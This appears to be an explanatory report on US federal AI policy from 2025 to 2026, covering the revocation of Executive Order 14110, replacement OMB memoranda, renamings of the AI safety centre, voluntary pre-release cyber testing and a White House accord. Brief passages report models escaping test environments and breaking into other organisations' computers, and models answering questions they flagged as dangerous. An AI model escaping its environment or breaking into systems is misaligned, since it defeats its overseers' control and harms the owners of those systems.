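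A single federal standard would be simpler, and it could restore the advance notice of training that the states left out. But if Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without imposing its own reporting duties, the public would know less about the largest models than it does now.

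## What revocation ended and what outlasted it

The legal form of each measure under Executive Order 14110 largely determined whether it outlasted the order. California and New York wrote the order's compute threshold into state statutes, which the president cannot revoke. Most of what federal agencies created under the order had weaker protection. Some of it ended with the order on 20 January 2025, some lasted until an official replaced it, and a few duties continue because Congress requires them.

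### The orders of 20 and 23 January 2025

President Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Section 2 lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, many of them on climate, Covid-19 or racial equity, and includes Executive Order 14110 as item (ggg). The new order's purpose section does not mention AI.

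Once an order is revoked, officials no longer have to follow it, but what they have already done under it is not undone. For example, reports remain published, and AI specialists hired under the order keep their jobs. Trump therefore also told the directors of two White House policy councils to review all actions taken under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

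Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ordered a separate review for AI. His advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

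That last condition meant that an agency still had to follow the legal procedure for repeal before dropping a binding regulation, even if the president disliked it. The order did not require the advisers to publish a list of what they kept and cancelled, so outsiders have to trace each item separately.

Even official documents confuse Executive Order 14148, which revoked the 2023 order, with Executive Order 14179. The latter opens by saying that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but none of its sections cancels anything, and section 5 already calls the 2023 order "revoked". In December 2025, Trump wrote in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had revoked his predecessor's policy through Executive Order 14179. The notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* correctly credit Executive Order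 14148. The difference matters because Executive Order 14148 cancelled the 2023 order immediately and completely on 20 January 2025, while the review that followed was selective.

Biden's Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, signed on 14 January 2025, was not on the list of 78 and remained in force until Trump revoked it on 23 July.

### The duty to report on large models

A duty that rests only on an executive order lapses when the president revokes the order. Under Section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce had to require information from companies developing the most powerful models. After 20 January 2025 the Secretary no longer had to do this, and the order's interim thresholds no longer applied.

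The government's power to ask for the information came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, not from Biden's order, and an older order had passed that power to the Commerce Department. Neither of Trump's January orders changed the statute or the delegation, so the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have continued to survey AI companies on its own initiative, as it does with other industries. Section 705 expires unless Congress renews it, but that was also true before the revocation.

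It is unclear exactly when the information requests ended. BIS sent its mandatory survey in January 2024, and a company that answered had nothing more to do until BIS asked again. The revocation did not expressly withdraw a demand BIS had already made under the statute. Because the answers are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether BIS formally closed the survey or just stopped asking.

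### Proposed rules and final rules

A proposed rule has no legal effect, so a new administration can abandon it by taking no action; a notice of withdrawal is optional. BIS's plan for quarterly reports from AI developers was still a proposed rule in January 2025. It would have amended BIS's existing industrial survey regulations, which did not depend on the 2023 order.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it called the information "vital" for ensuring that AI models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. Because the rule had not been made final, the bureau's new leadership did not have to explain why it stopped pursuing the proposal.

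The Commerce Department's other proposal, on foreign customers of US cloud companies, rested only partly on the 2023 order. The requirement to report the training of large models came from Biden's order, but the requirement to check customers' identities came from an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021. That order is not among the 78 documents he revoked four years later, so the department could still use it to finish the identity-check rule. After such a long gap, it would probably ask for public comments again.

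A final rule is much harder to remove. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency repealing a rule must normally publish its plan, consider public comments and give good reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not adequately explained its decision.

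The 2023 order produced few final rules. One rule it encouraged updated the H-1B visa programme, which lets US employers hire skilled foreign workers. Section 5.1 directed the Department of Homeland Security to continue modernising the programme, partly to attract AI experts. The final rule took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before the revocation. The revocation did not affect the rule, because the department had proposed it before Biden signed the order and the rule's legal authority came from immigration statutes.

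An administration can still weaken a final rule by not enforcing it. In January 2025 BIS published a rule that extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. The rule was based on export control law rather than the 2023 order. Companies were due to comply with its main requirements from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce them and said it would formally repeal the rule later, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft of a new chip rule before publishing it, so companies' obligations did not change.

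### Guidance from NIST and Homeland Security

Guidance remains available until the agency withdraws it, which usually requires no public comment. Neither of the January orders mentions NIST's guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework was the safer of NIST's two main documents from withdrawal, because Congress had called for it and NIST had published it before the 2023 order. NIST wrote the companion on generative AI because of the order, but companies could still follow its advice after the order was revoked.

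Later policy threatened the content of this guidance more than the revocation did. In July 2025, the administration published the AI Action Plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. That would change the advice but keep the framework. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has a new title but still lists guidelines, standards and testing among the agency's tasks.

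The revocation mattered more for the Department of Homeland Security's voluntary guidelines for critical infrastructure, because it cancelled the instruction to start making parts of them mandatory. Regulators with their own statutory powers could still impose similar requirements.

### The OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI

An OMB memorandum stays in force until OMB withdraws or replaces it. M-24-10, the 2024 memorandum on agencies' own use of AI, therefore remained in force for 73 days after the 2023 order was revoked.

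M-24-10, which OMB (2024) titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also had a basis in statute. Its opening paragraph cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 alongside the order. The 2020 Act requires OMB to issue guidance on agency use of AI, so OMB could rewrite the memorandum but was not supposed to leave agencies without one.

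During those 73 days, the memorandum still formally required agencies to check their systems for discrimination. But it took its definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" from a 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump had revoked in the same list.

Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise M-24-10 and its companion on buying AI, M-24-18. OMB replaced both on 3 April. The new memorandum on agencies' use of AI is M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It keeps much of the old structure but changes several of the protections:

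| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with special safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| If an agency does not comply | Stop using the system | Stop using the system |
| Extra time | Up to a year, with OMB's approval | No provision |
| Waivers | By the Chief AI Officer, with a public summary | Same |
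| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
| Differences between groups | Test for significant disparities in performance | Assess effects on civil rights, including unlawful discrimination |
| Telling people about an adverse decision | Required | No provision |
| Choosing a human instead of AI | Required where practicable | Only for pilots, when possible |
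| Human review of a decision | Where practicable | When appropriate |

Agencies still need a Chief AI Officer, and the largest still need a governance board. Agencies must also test high-impact systems before using them, have someone independent review the assessment, monitor the systems and train the people who operate them. A stricter provision now requires a named official to sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use, which will make it harder for an agency to claim later that nobody was responsible.

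Agencies had been required to apply the safeguards since 1 December 2024, but the new text made a substantial concession by giving them until April 2026. During those 16 months, a department could use a system that helped decide disability claims without having completed all the safeguards, unless another law prohibited it.

Removing the duty to notify people may have longer-lasting effects. A person who does not know that software contributed to a decision has little reason to ask a human to check the software's work. Other laws often require an agency to explain why it refused a benefit, but the explanation may not mention AI. The right to human review is therefore less useful under M-25-21, although its wording is close to the old version's.

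The provisions on discrimination changed because the administration objected to the "disparate impacts" standard. Under M-24-10, agencies were to measure whether a system worked less well for some demographic groups and to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or less equity. Under M-25-21, they are to assess effects on civil rights and plan how to deal with harms such as unlawful discrimination. A careful agency would probably still run many of the same tests, because it cannot rule out discrimination without comparing groups, but a less careful agency could do much less.

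OMB also shortened its list of uses that automatically count as sensitive. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes that election systems and copying a person's likeness without consent are no longer on it. Reading people's emotions and detecting cheating by students are also gone from the list. An agency must still apply the safeguards to these uses if it judges that they meet the general definition of high-impact AI. For uses that remain on the list, an official who thinks the definition does not apply now only has to notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. Under M-24-10, the Chief AI Officer had to make that decision personally, based on a risk assessment, and report it to OMB.

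M-24-10 only encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's framework, although Ropes & Gray's *White House Issues Guidance on Use and Procurement of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the new memorandum as a departure from a general requirement to follow the framework. M-24-10 already required the public disclosure of waivers, which Brookings presents as new.

### The OMB memorandum on buying AI

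M-24-18, the 2024 memorandum on buying AI, had little time to affect purchases. It was to apply to calls for bids issued from 23 March 2025, but OMB cancelled it on 3 April. Its replacement, M-25-22, applies only to calls for bids issued from 30 September 2025, 180 days after the cancellation. For almost six months, new calls for bids fell under neither memorandum, although general purchasing law still applied.

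OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) aimed to use AI and protect the public from its potential risks and harms, while OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, stresses competition, value for taxpayers and cooperation among an agency's specialists. M-25-22 also makes it policy to buy American AI as far as the law allows. The White House (2025) presented both new memoranda as a way to speed up adoption, and its announcement quoted a senior technology official who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the delays.

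M-25-22, the new purchasing memorandum, is firmer on government data than M-24-10 was. M-24-10 advised agencies to consider contract terms that would stop suppliers from using federal information to improve their commercial products. Under M-25-22, agencies' purchasing procedures should ensure that contracts permanently prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also consider whether to require suppliers to disclose any AI they use to carry out a contract, because a company hired to write a report, for example, might use a chatbot without telling the agency.

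M-25-22 also changes how agencies write contracts by encouraging them to specify the result they want instead of prescribing every task, according to a comparison by the law firm Perkins Coie, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines*. This gives suppliers more freedom, but agencies then need good tests to know whether they got the result.

In July 2025, Trump added a political condition through a separate order, under which agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He could have added it whether or not the 2023 order existed. OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) records that the US government's representative added M-25-22 to the OECD's database of AI policies in May 2026, so the memo was apparently still current 13 months after OMB issued it.

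### Duties set by statute

Agencies publish annual inventories of how they use AI. Trump introduced these in a December 2020 order, and two years later Congress required them by statute in the Advancing American AI Act. The revocation therefore left that duty in place, and M-25-21 keeps the inventories, with the same exceptions for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

Statutory duties can also end. Congress required the inventories for only about five years, so that duty will expire in early 2028 unless Congress extends it. Under the AI in Government Act, agencies' plans for complying with OMB's guidance are due every two years until 2036.

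The post of Chief AI Officer has less protection, though it looks equally permanent. OMB first based it on Biden's order, in M-24-10, and now bases it on Executive Order 14179 and Trump's December 2020 order, in M-25-21. The post survived because OMB wanted to keep it, and a future director could abolish it with another memorandum.

### The AI Safety Institute after January 2025

The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST by its own decision, so the institute did not depend on the 2023 order. It kept working after the revocation and in February 2025 announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models.

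In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation. CAISI remained a small testing body and continued to work on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

In the autumn of 2026, CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Morales (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, that Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change in terminology applied across the government, although some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’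 means for the Pentagon*.

The partnership with Scale produced its first public result that October, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The questions concern knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a substance. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models often answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous. The government's choice of chemistry suggests that the centre had not abandoned its original concerns.

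ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

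The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to political interference with the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

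In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the centre by statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a Commerce Secretary could no longer close the centre on their own authority, though the statute would not by itself provide a director or a larger budget.

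### The advisory board and the national security memorandum

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board lost its members on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, when the department's acting head ended all advisory committee memberships. The board, which included the heads of leading AI companies, had published a framework in November 2024 on who should be responsible for AI safety in critical infrastructure. The decision also removed the members of a board that investigated major cyberattacks and was unrelated to the 2023 order.

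The 2023 order called for a national security memorandum, which Biden issued as a separate directive in October 2024. Among other things, it made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. Trump did not include the memorandum among the 78 documents he cancelled on 20 January. In section 3(c) of Executive Order 14148, he instead directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

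The reviews under Executive Order 14148 led the White House to issue a second round of cancellations in March 2025, titled *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. A president can replace a national security memorandum with a classified one, so the public may not learn how much of the 2024 memorandum officials still follow.

### What became of each item

| Provision | Legal vehicle | Position on 19 January 2025 | Position now |
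|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for large models and clusters | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act | In force; BIS had carried out one survey | Ended with the order; the older delegation of survey powers was not revoked |
| Quarterly reports to BIS | Proposed rule | Comments closed, not final | No legal effect |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Proposed rule | Not final | No legal effect; Trump's 2021 order on identity checks was not revoked with it |
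| H-1B visa changes | Final rule | In force for two days | Unaffected by the revocation |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance, called for by statute | Voluntary | Not withdrawn by either January order |
| NIST's generative AI companion | Guidance | Voluntary | Not withdrawn by either January order |
| Critical infrastructure guidelines | Guidance | Voluntary, with an instruction to start making parts mandatory | Instruction cancelled |
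| M-24-10 on using AI | OMB memorandum | Minimum practices binding on agencies | Replaced by M-25-21 |
| M-24-18 on buying AI | OMB memorandum | Issued, but not yet applicable to new calls for bids | Replaced by M-25-22 |
| Chief AI Officers | Executive order and OMB memorandum | Required | Kept by M-25-21 |
| Agencies' AI inventories | Statute | Required | Still required |
| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | Testing models under voluntary agreements | Renamed twice, no permanent head |
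| AI Safety and Security Board | Advisory committee | 22 members | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
| October 2024 national security memorandum | Presidential memorandum | In force | Placed under review; public status unclear |

### Effects of revocation, staffing and later policy

Revoking the 2023 order was only one of several decisions by Trump that affected federal AI policy after January 2025. A fair way to judge its effect is to ask what would have happened if he had left the order alone but made all his other decisions.

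The Homeland Security board would have been dismissed even without the revocation, because the dismissal applied to every advisory committee in the department. CAISI would also still have lost two directors in 2026, and Lutnick could have renamed the centre without the revocation. The centre's failure to publish test results is harder to explain. It could reflect a staff shortage, a political decision or both, but the 2023 order did not require the centre to publish its findings.

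The changes to the OMB memoranda were more closely connected to the revocation. OMB could have rewritten the memoranda under the two statutes at any time, but section 10.1 of the 2023 order required guidance on most of the practices that M-25-21 weakened, including notice to people affected by a decision. The revocation ended that requirement, and Executive Order 14179 gave OMB a deadline for revising the memoranda.

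Even the end of the reporting duty in the two proposed rules was partly a matter of choice. A Commerce Secretary who opposed the BIS proposal could have delayed it for years while the order was in place, and one who favoured it could have used section 705 to pursue it after the revocation. The revocation made the proposal easy to abandon, because a Secretary who dropped it while the order stood would have been ignoring a direct instruction to collect information "on an ongoing basis".

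### Was the revocation mostly symbolic?

One view is that the order had largely served its purpose by the time Trump revoked it. Most of its tasks had deadlines within a year, and many produced reports or guidance that outlasted the order. Brookings supports this view for the government's own use of AI, concluding that OMB had reinforced Biden's system rather than dismantled it. An agency could keep the inventory it had built, the Chief AI Officer it had appointed and the software testing skills it had learned.

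Brookings is right about the structure, but it understates the loss of protections for people affected by AI decisions. It also discusses only the two OMB memoranda. Both administrations had reason to keep these, because Congress required guidance and agencies wanted to use AI. Their survival is therefore poor evidence about duties on companies, which Congress had not required and the new administration did not want.

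The opposing view is that the revocation ended the government's only means of seeing how companies train the largest models. No other federal requirement made companies disclose how they trained, protected and tested these models. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside testers they choose. That overstates the reliance, because CAISI also tests models, but it can only test what companies agree to show it.

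This view is more convincing as a principle than as an account of what the government lost. BIS had sent one survey in a year and never finished the permanent rule. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they would have fallen below the order's reporting threshold for models. The duty to report computing clusters might still have applied. Nobody outside the government knows whether officials learned anything important from the survey answers.

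The government mainly lost the regular reporting system it was about to build, which would have required companies to give advance notice of large training runs. Neither the state laws nor voluntary testing replaces that notice. The revocation therefore had a practical effect on the companies training the largest models, even though most of the documents written under the 2023 order survived it.

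## The voluntary arrangements that followed in 2026

After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the federal government could no longer require companies to tell it about the large models they were training. In 2026 his administration began asking developers to voluntarily give it early access to their models, which can reveal more than a written report.

### Models that find software flaws

The change began with cybersecurity. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (May 2026) attributed it to a new class of models that could find software flaws with extraordinary speed and precision. Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from public use over safety concerns.

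A software flaw is a mistake in the code that an attacker may be able to use to steal data or take over a machine. Finding serious flaws used to take scarce specialists a long time. A model that finds them quickly helps both the software's owner, who can repair the code, and criminals, who can break in. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and a small hospital may take weeks to install a repair once it is available.

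It therefore matters who gets such a model first. If the owners of important software can use it a month before everyone else, they can find and repair the worst flaws in that time. Much of what the administration did in 2026 was meant to give defenders this head start.

### The testing agreements of 5 May

The first step came on 5 May 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, announced new testing agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could assess their capabilities and security, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The centre had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under the Biden administration.

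The new agreements also allow the government to test models after release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. These tests are useful because users often find abilities and ways around safeguards that nobody noticed beforehand. The centre took on this work during a rapid turnover of directors.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House was also preparing an executive order. On 21 May it abandoned a draft that would have provided for 90 days of early access. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for at most 30 days. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is five typed pages long, while the 2023 order ran to 36 printed pages.

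Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
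3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports, such as one by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), often described them as a preview before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the two releases, so a developer could give its partners anywhere from a day to several months. The government's own access could also be as short as a day, because 30 days is a maximum.

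Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or agencies from using powers they already have. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers who discuss voluntary access with the government therefore know that it may also be willing to compel them.

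The order does bind officials. CISA had until 2 July to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' computers. By the same date, the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse in which companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Attorney General must also give priority to prosecuting people under existing criminal laws for using AI to break into computers.

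Trump's order does not mention CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role, and the NSA decides which models the order covers. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against outside threats. This leaves a large gap, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Such models were among the main worries behind the 2023 order.

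### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

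The next day, officials discussed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. By September a coalition from the political left and right was calling for publication, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview, as Stan (2026) explained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

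The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and has since obtained 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received copies, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later refused to hand over key documents. The framework was therefore still secret in early November.

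The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and some questions might reveal unrepaired flaws that the government has found. It is much harder to justify hiding the procedure, such as how to submit a model, who can use it and how the government protects it from theft.

Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the framework. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. A start-up can hardly do that without knowing whether its model is likely to be covered.

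### The 2023 duty and the 2026 framework compared

| | 2023 order, section 4.2(a) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or a large computing cluster | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Timing | Before and during training, and afterwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security, test results and clusters | Access to the model |
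| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Compulsion | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Secrecy | Public criteria, confidential answers | Classified criteria, unpublished framework, confidential access |

The new trigger tests what a model can do, which avoids the main weakness of the old one. The 2023 threshold for general models missed any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however well it could hack. The new test would catch such a model, but only if the NSA can run it. The government can't test an unreleased model that its developer doesn't disclose, whereas the 2023 duty required developers to notify the government.

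Access to a model also lets the government judge it better than company reports do. The 2023 order allowed a company that had never tested for a danger to report no result, while a government team with access can run that test itself. But the team sees the model near the end of its development, when a thief may already have copied the weights and the company may have used the model internally for months. The 2023 reports would have covered planned training and the protection of weights much earlier.

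The government kept companies' answers confidential under the 2023 order, but anyone could read the criteria in the Federal Register and argue that they were too high or too low. Under the 2026 framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold would cover the leading models.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a broader set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

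The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not break into other systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal checks.** A team inside the company verifies that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
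- **External audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement, on the theory that the people who run a risky activity should not be the only ones who check it. The accord covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409 does, and it applies during training. The passage on breaking into other systems responds to recent incidents, which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed, in which their models got out of test environments.

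The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", which is close to how campaigners describe UNESCO recommendations. He also compared it to a constitution (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

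The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Roll Call reported that the text allows for the four layers to become binding law later, which is consistent with Amodei's view. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which a future law could cite.

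Parts of the accord could become enforceable sooner in California. If a company wrote the four layers into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 and then neglected them, the state's attorney general could probably sue.

### The Senate bill blocked the same day

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) identifies it as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner requested unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block by objecting. Roll Call reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected. The Senate did not vote on the bill, so the outcome does not show how many senators supported it.

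Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of frontier models would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to their models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day deadline is longer than California's 15 days, but the guaranteed access goes beyond anything in the state laws or the 2023 order.

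Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", the complaint behind Executive Order 14365. Some Republicans were closer to Warner. In a newspaper article that day, Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release.

Cruz said he was still working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That morning, however, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and might not produce a bill before the November elections.

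### The Paris Call

The United States did not join a similar international text that autumn. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

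OpenAI and Anthropic signed both this text and the White House accord. Google and Meta signed only the accord, so they may have been more willing to make promises to their own government than to a group of foreign ones.

### Evidence that companies have taken part

There is little public evidence of compliance. Five developers have signed testing agreements since 2024, and the largest companies attended the August meeting. But the government has not published a list of models that developers submitted under Executive Order 14409, or of models that the NSA designated. The testing centre also no longer publishes its reports.

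The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says Trump has taken control of releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy.

The suspension of Anthropic's model and the companies' dependence on the government for contracts and export licences make this believable. But the order gives officials no power to hold back a model, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell advice from pressure. The difference matters in law because a president would need a statute to force companies to delay releases, just as Truman needed one to seize the steel mills. But a company that officially volunteers has little to challenge in court, even if it felt it had no choice.

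It will also be hard to see whether companies comply with the accord. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, so outsiders may learn of a failure only if the company discloses it. Companies do sometimes disclose embarrassing failures, as they did with the incidents of 2026.

### The case for and against voluntary access

Supporters can point out that voluntary access was available within weeks, while Congress has argued over AI legislation for years. Voluntary access also avoids a lawsuit over whether the Defense Production Act covers AI safety. Companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them, and they benefit from the expertise of the NSA, which knows more about hacking than almost any private firm. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to gain closer cooperation with security agencies, although they may also face more probing questions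 about their models' design and training data.

Voluntary testing can also help prepare for legislation. Skadden expects that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. If legislators know how long a useful test takes, they can use that evidence to choose between 30, 45 and 90 days.

The developer with the most worrying model may have the most reason to avoid a voluntary test. A company that is a month behind a competitor and suspects that its new model can break into banks could lose weeks to a review that confirms the suspicion, and it breaks no rule by not asking for one. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told CGTN that the government must be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

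Financial pressure makes such a choice more likely. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But according to Basu, the New York Times reported that day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

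Voluntary access probably works fairly well for a few large companies that deal with the federal government constantly and fear stricter rules. It works much less well for developers the government has never heard of, or for any company once the threat of legislation fades.

Requiring developers to notify the government when they have a powerful model would close the worst of these gaps without requiring licences. Officials would know the model existed and could ask to test it. Section 3(c) rules out licences, preclearance and permits under the framework but does not mention reporting. The Commerce Department could try to require such notices without a new law as long as Congress keeps section 705 of the Defense Production Act in force, though it would face the same legal objections as in 2024.
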